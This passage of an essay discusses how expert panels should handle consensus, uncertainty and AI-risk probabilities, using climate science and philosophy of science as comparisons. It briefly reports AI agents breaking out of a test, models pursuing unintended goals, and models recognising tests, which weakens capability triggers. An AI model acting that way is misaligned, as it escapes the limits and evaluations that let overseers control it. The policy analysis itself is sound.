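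The IPCC had disclosed the omission. Critics of the article accused Oppenheimer's group of making several misleading statements and denied that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the danger, according to India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They had a point, since scientists who say they have left out what they cannot calculate are not hiding anything. But a minister is more likely to remember "59 centimetres" than the note beneath it. By UCAR's count, over 650 experts had already reviewed that volume, so more reviewers would probably not have helped.

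In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for sea-level rise, and added that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. This is more useful than the British annex's remark that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, because the IPCC gave a size, a date and a physical cause.

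In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) found that IPCC assessments had underestimated at least some of the main effects of warming and had overestimated effects less often. They suggested that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and they demand more evidence for alarming claims than for dull ones. But this pattern should not be exaggerated. When a newspaper article claimed that scientists had got climate change badly wrong, a climate researcher quoted by Science Feedback replied that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

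It is unclear whether such habits lead experts to overstate or understate the risks of AI. Experts were too cautious about how fast AI would improve, which fits the pattern that Brysse and colleagues described. But people who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to study its dangers, and a panel of such people might be more comfortable making alarming claims than reassuring ones. The past restraint of climate scientists therefore doesn't show that the real risk from AI is higher than the consensus.

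The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore went further in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), arguing that a lack of unanimity is no reason to distrust a group of scientists. They argued that a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion behind it, which improves when the others have to take a minority seriously. They proposed that a group could present a position as its own while reporting that some members disagreed. If the minority also confirmed that the others had heard it fairly, a vote of 35 to 5 could be more convincing than the UN panel's unexplained "broad consensus".

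In *Keep It Complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, recommended that experts give "plural and conditional" advice, presenting several reasonable conclusions and the assumptions behind each instead of a single answer. On AI, a panel might report that the risk is small if companies can reliably detect deception in their models, and large if they cannot and the models keep improving. Ministers would then know what to find out next, but they would also find it easier to pick whichever conclusion suited them.

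### The case for a single agreed statement

When experts report separately, a minister can nearly always find one who supports the policy the minister already prefers. Companies can do the same, and tobacco firms spent decades publicising the few scientists who doubted that smoking caused cancer. One of the best reasons to want a consensus is that a joint statement makes it harder to present a handful of dissenters as half the field.

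Agreed statements have also had large effects. The IPCC's first report concluded that the world would probably warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Despite their criticism of consensus, Oppenheimer and colleagues credited that conclusion with helping to bring about the United Nations climate convention. They thought consensus had mattered most while governments still doubted the basic science. Once the science was credible, they thought, governments had more use for a full account of the remaining uncertainty.

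AI safety is at an earlier stage than climate science was in 1990, which strengthens the case for some agreed text. But climate scientists could then draw on a century of physics and long temperature records, and AI experts have nothing comparable for loss of control. They could agree that models sometimes pursue goals nobody intended, that agents have broken out of a test, and that no one can yet guarantee control of much more capable systems. They disagree about the chance of a catastrophe, and summarizing all their views in one adjective would conceal that.

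People can also come to treat agreement with a consensus as a test of loyalty. Pielke (2006), in *On the Value of "Consensus"*, accepted the IPCC's findings but complained that people used the word "consensus" mainly to advance political agendas, and that anyone who discussed it risked being labelled a sceptic. A young AI researcher with doubts about a widely signed statement, in either direction, might reasonably decide to keep quiet. If enough people do that, the statement will seem better supported each year even without new evidence.

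### How much evidence is enough

Scientists never prove a claim beyond all doubt, so they have to decide when the evidence is good enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision involves a value judgement, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

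If F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a missed danger, warning people is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds F / (F + M). That threshold is 1% for someone who thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 20% for someone who thinks it is four times as bad. Two scientists who both put the risk at 5% could therefore vote differently on whether to issue a warning, such as one of the EU panel's qualified alerts, and two who vote the same way could have very different estimates of the risk.

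Heather Douglas, another philosopher, showed in 2000 that scientists make such judgements long before the final report. In her best-known example, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions to see whether dioxin causes cancer, and counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to classify the borderline slides, and calling them cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling them harmless could endanger people's health. AI testers face a similar choice when a model does something ambiguous, such as deleting a log file, possibly for an innocent reason.

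Gregor Betz argued in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) that scientists can avoid value judgements by hedging. They can weaken the claim that a chemical is dangerous, by reporting a range or stating what would follow from certain assumptions, until nobody could reasonably doubt it. Politicians can then decide what to do. This is good advice for anyone who drafts a risk assessment, and roughly what the IPCC tries to do.

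Hedging works less well when very little is known, because claims that nobody could doubt may be useless, like the UN panel's remark that science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. To be more informative, experts have to accept some risk of being wrong. They also have to choose which possibilities to mention. Betz's method keeps many value judgements out of the findings, but experts still have to make these choices and should explain them.

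### Whether a government should use the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of extinction from AI and find none good enough for policy. Insurers count similar cases, but extinction from AI has none. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but no theory of that quality exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who spent months on the question.

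A good forecasting record on other subjects does not show that someone can estimate very small risks accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet showing reliably that this forecaster was worse would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high on average, since people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

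Their deepest political objection is that a government owes people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and "several experts have a feeling of about 10%" is not a good one, especially if the restriction falls on people who build or use open models and gain nothing from it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, agrees that data is lacking. Counting deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low estimate of extinction risk, but that estimate would describe today's systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

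Hickman, who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She believes that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events is useful and can help policymakers. A number at least commits its author to a definite estimate, while an expert who says "a serious possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens.

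Another reply is that governments have to work with rough and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning against the 1986 launch. The comparison is only partly fair, because the engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights. The article also responds to the worry that tiny probabilities could justify banning anything. It notes that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny, but this answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

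Uncertainty also counts against confident opposition to restrictions. Commenting on an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be sure that restrictive policies would increase the risk if nobody could estimate it. He agreed with them that governments should prefer policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, and he did not conclude that restrictions were right.

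Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no official should put a figure such as 10% into a cost-benefit calculation as if it came from an insurer. But a government often needs to know only whether the risk is above or below some level. Suppose a rule would cost £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £1 trillion if the danger is real. The rule pays for itself if the chance that the danger is real is above 0.1%. Experts whose estimates range from 1% to 20% could all support it. Someone who opposed it would have to explain why the chance is below 0.1% or why the rule wouldn't work.

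### The evidence dilemma

The hardest decisions are about when to act. The International AI Safety Report calls the choice between acting early and waiting the "evidence dilemma". It resembles a problem the British academic David Collingridge described in 1980, that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects.

In a simplified example, a precaution costs 10, a disaster would cost 1,000, and the danger has a 5% chance of being real. Never acting has an expected cost of 50, compared with 10 for acting now. The government could also wait a year for research that will settle the question, and pay for the precaution only if the danger proves real. Waiting has the lowest expected cost as long as a real danger has less than about a 19% chance of becoming unstoppable during that year.

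Multiplying 5% by 19% gives roughly 1%, which is also the cost of the precaution divided by the cost of the disaster. This is approximately true for other starting probabilities too. The minister therefore needs to know the chance that it will become too late to act during the wait. Answers to the usual survey question about extinction by 2100 don't provide this, but the minister could ask experts for it directly. In practice, waiting is less attractive because the research may not settle anything, and acting is less attractive because the precaution may not work.

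People who favour early action often cite the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions have risks too. Slowing AI down could delay a medical treatment, for example, and people could die for lack of it. His objection is strong against a rule of always choosing caution, but weaker where one possible harm is permanent and the other is a delay.

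Others want governments to act early in ways that produce evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that governments that demand strong evidence before regulating may never get it, because companies hold much of the information. They recommended measures such as requiring companies to document and report what they know. These measures are less burdensome than a ban and would be useful whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, so sceptics have as much reason to support them as anyone else.

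A third position is to decide now what would trigger action later. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes this approach, in which a developer whose model gains a certain dangerous ability must either have certain protections in place or delay. People who disagree about whether the ability will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The British scientists who advised on BSE gave ministers no such trigger. The weakness of the approach for AI is that someone has to notice when a model gains the ability, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

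The strictest position puts the burden of proof on developers. A public statement in October 2025, whose signatories included Bengio and Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Under most existing law, a company may build a system unless the government has grounds to stop it. The same 20-to-20 split on an expert panel would therefore let the company continue under existing law but keep the proposed ban in place.
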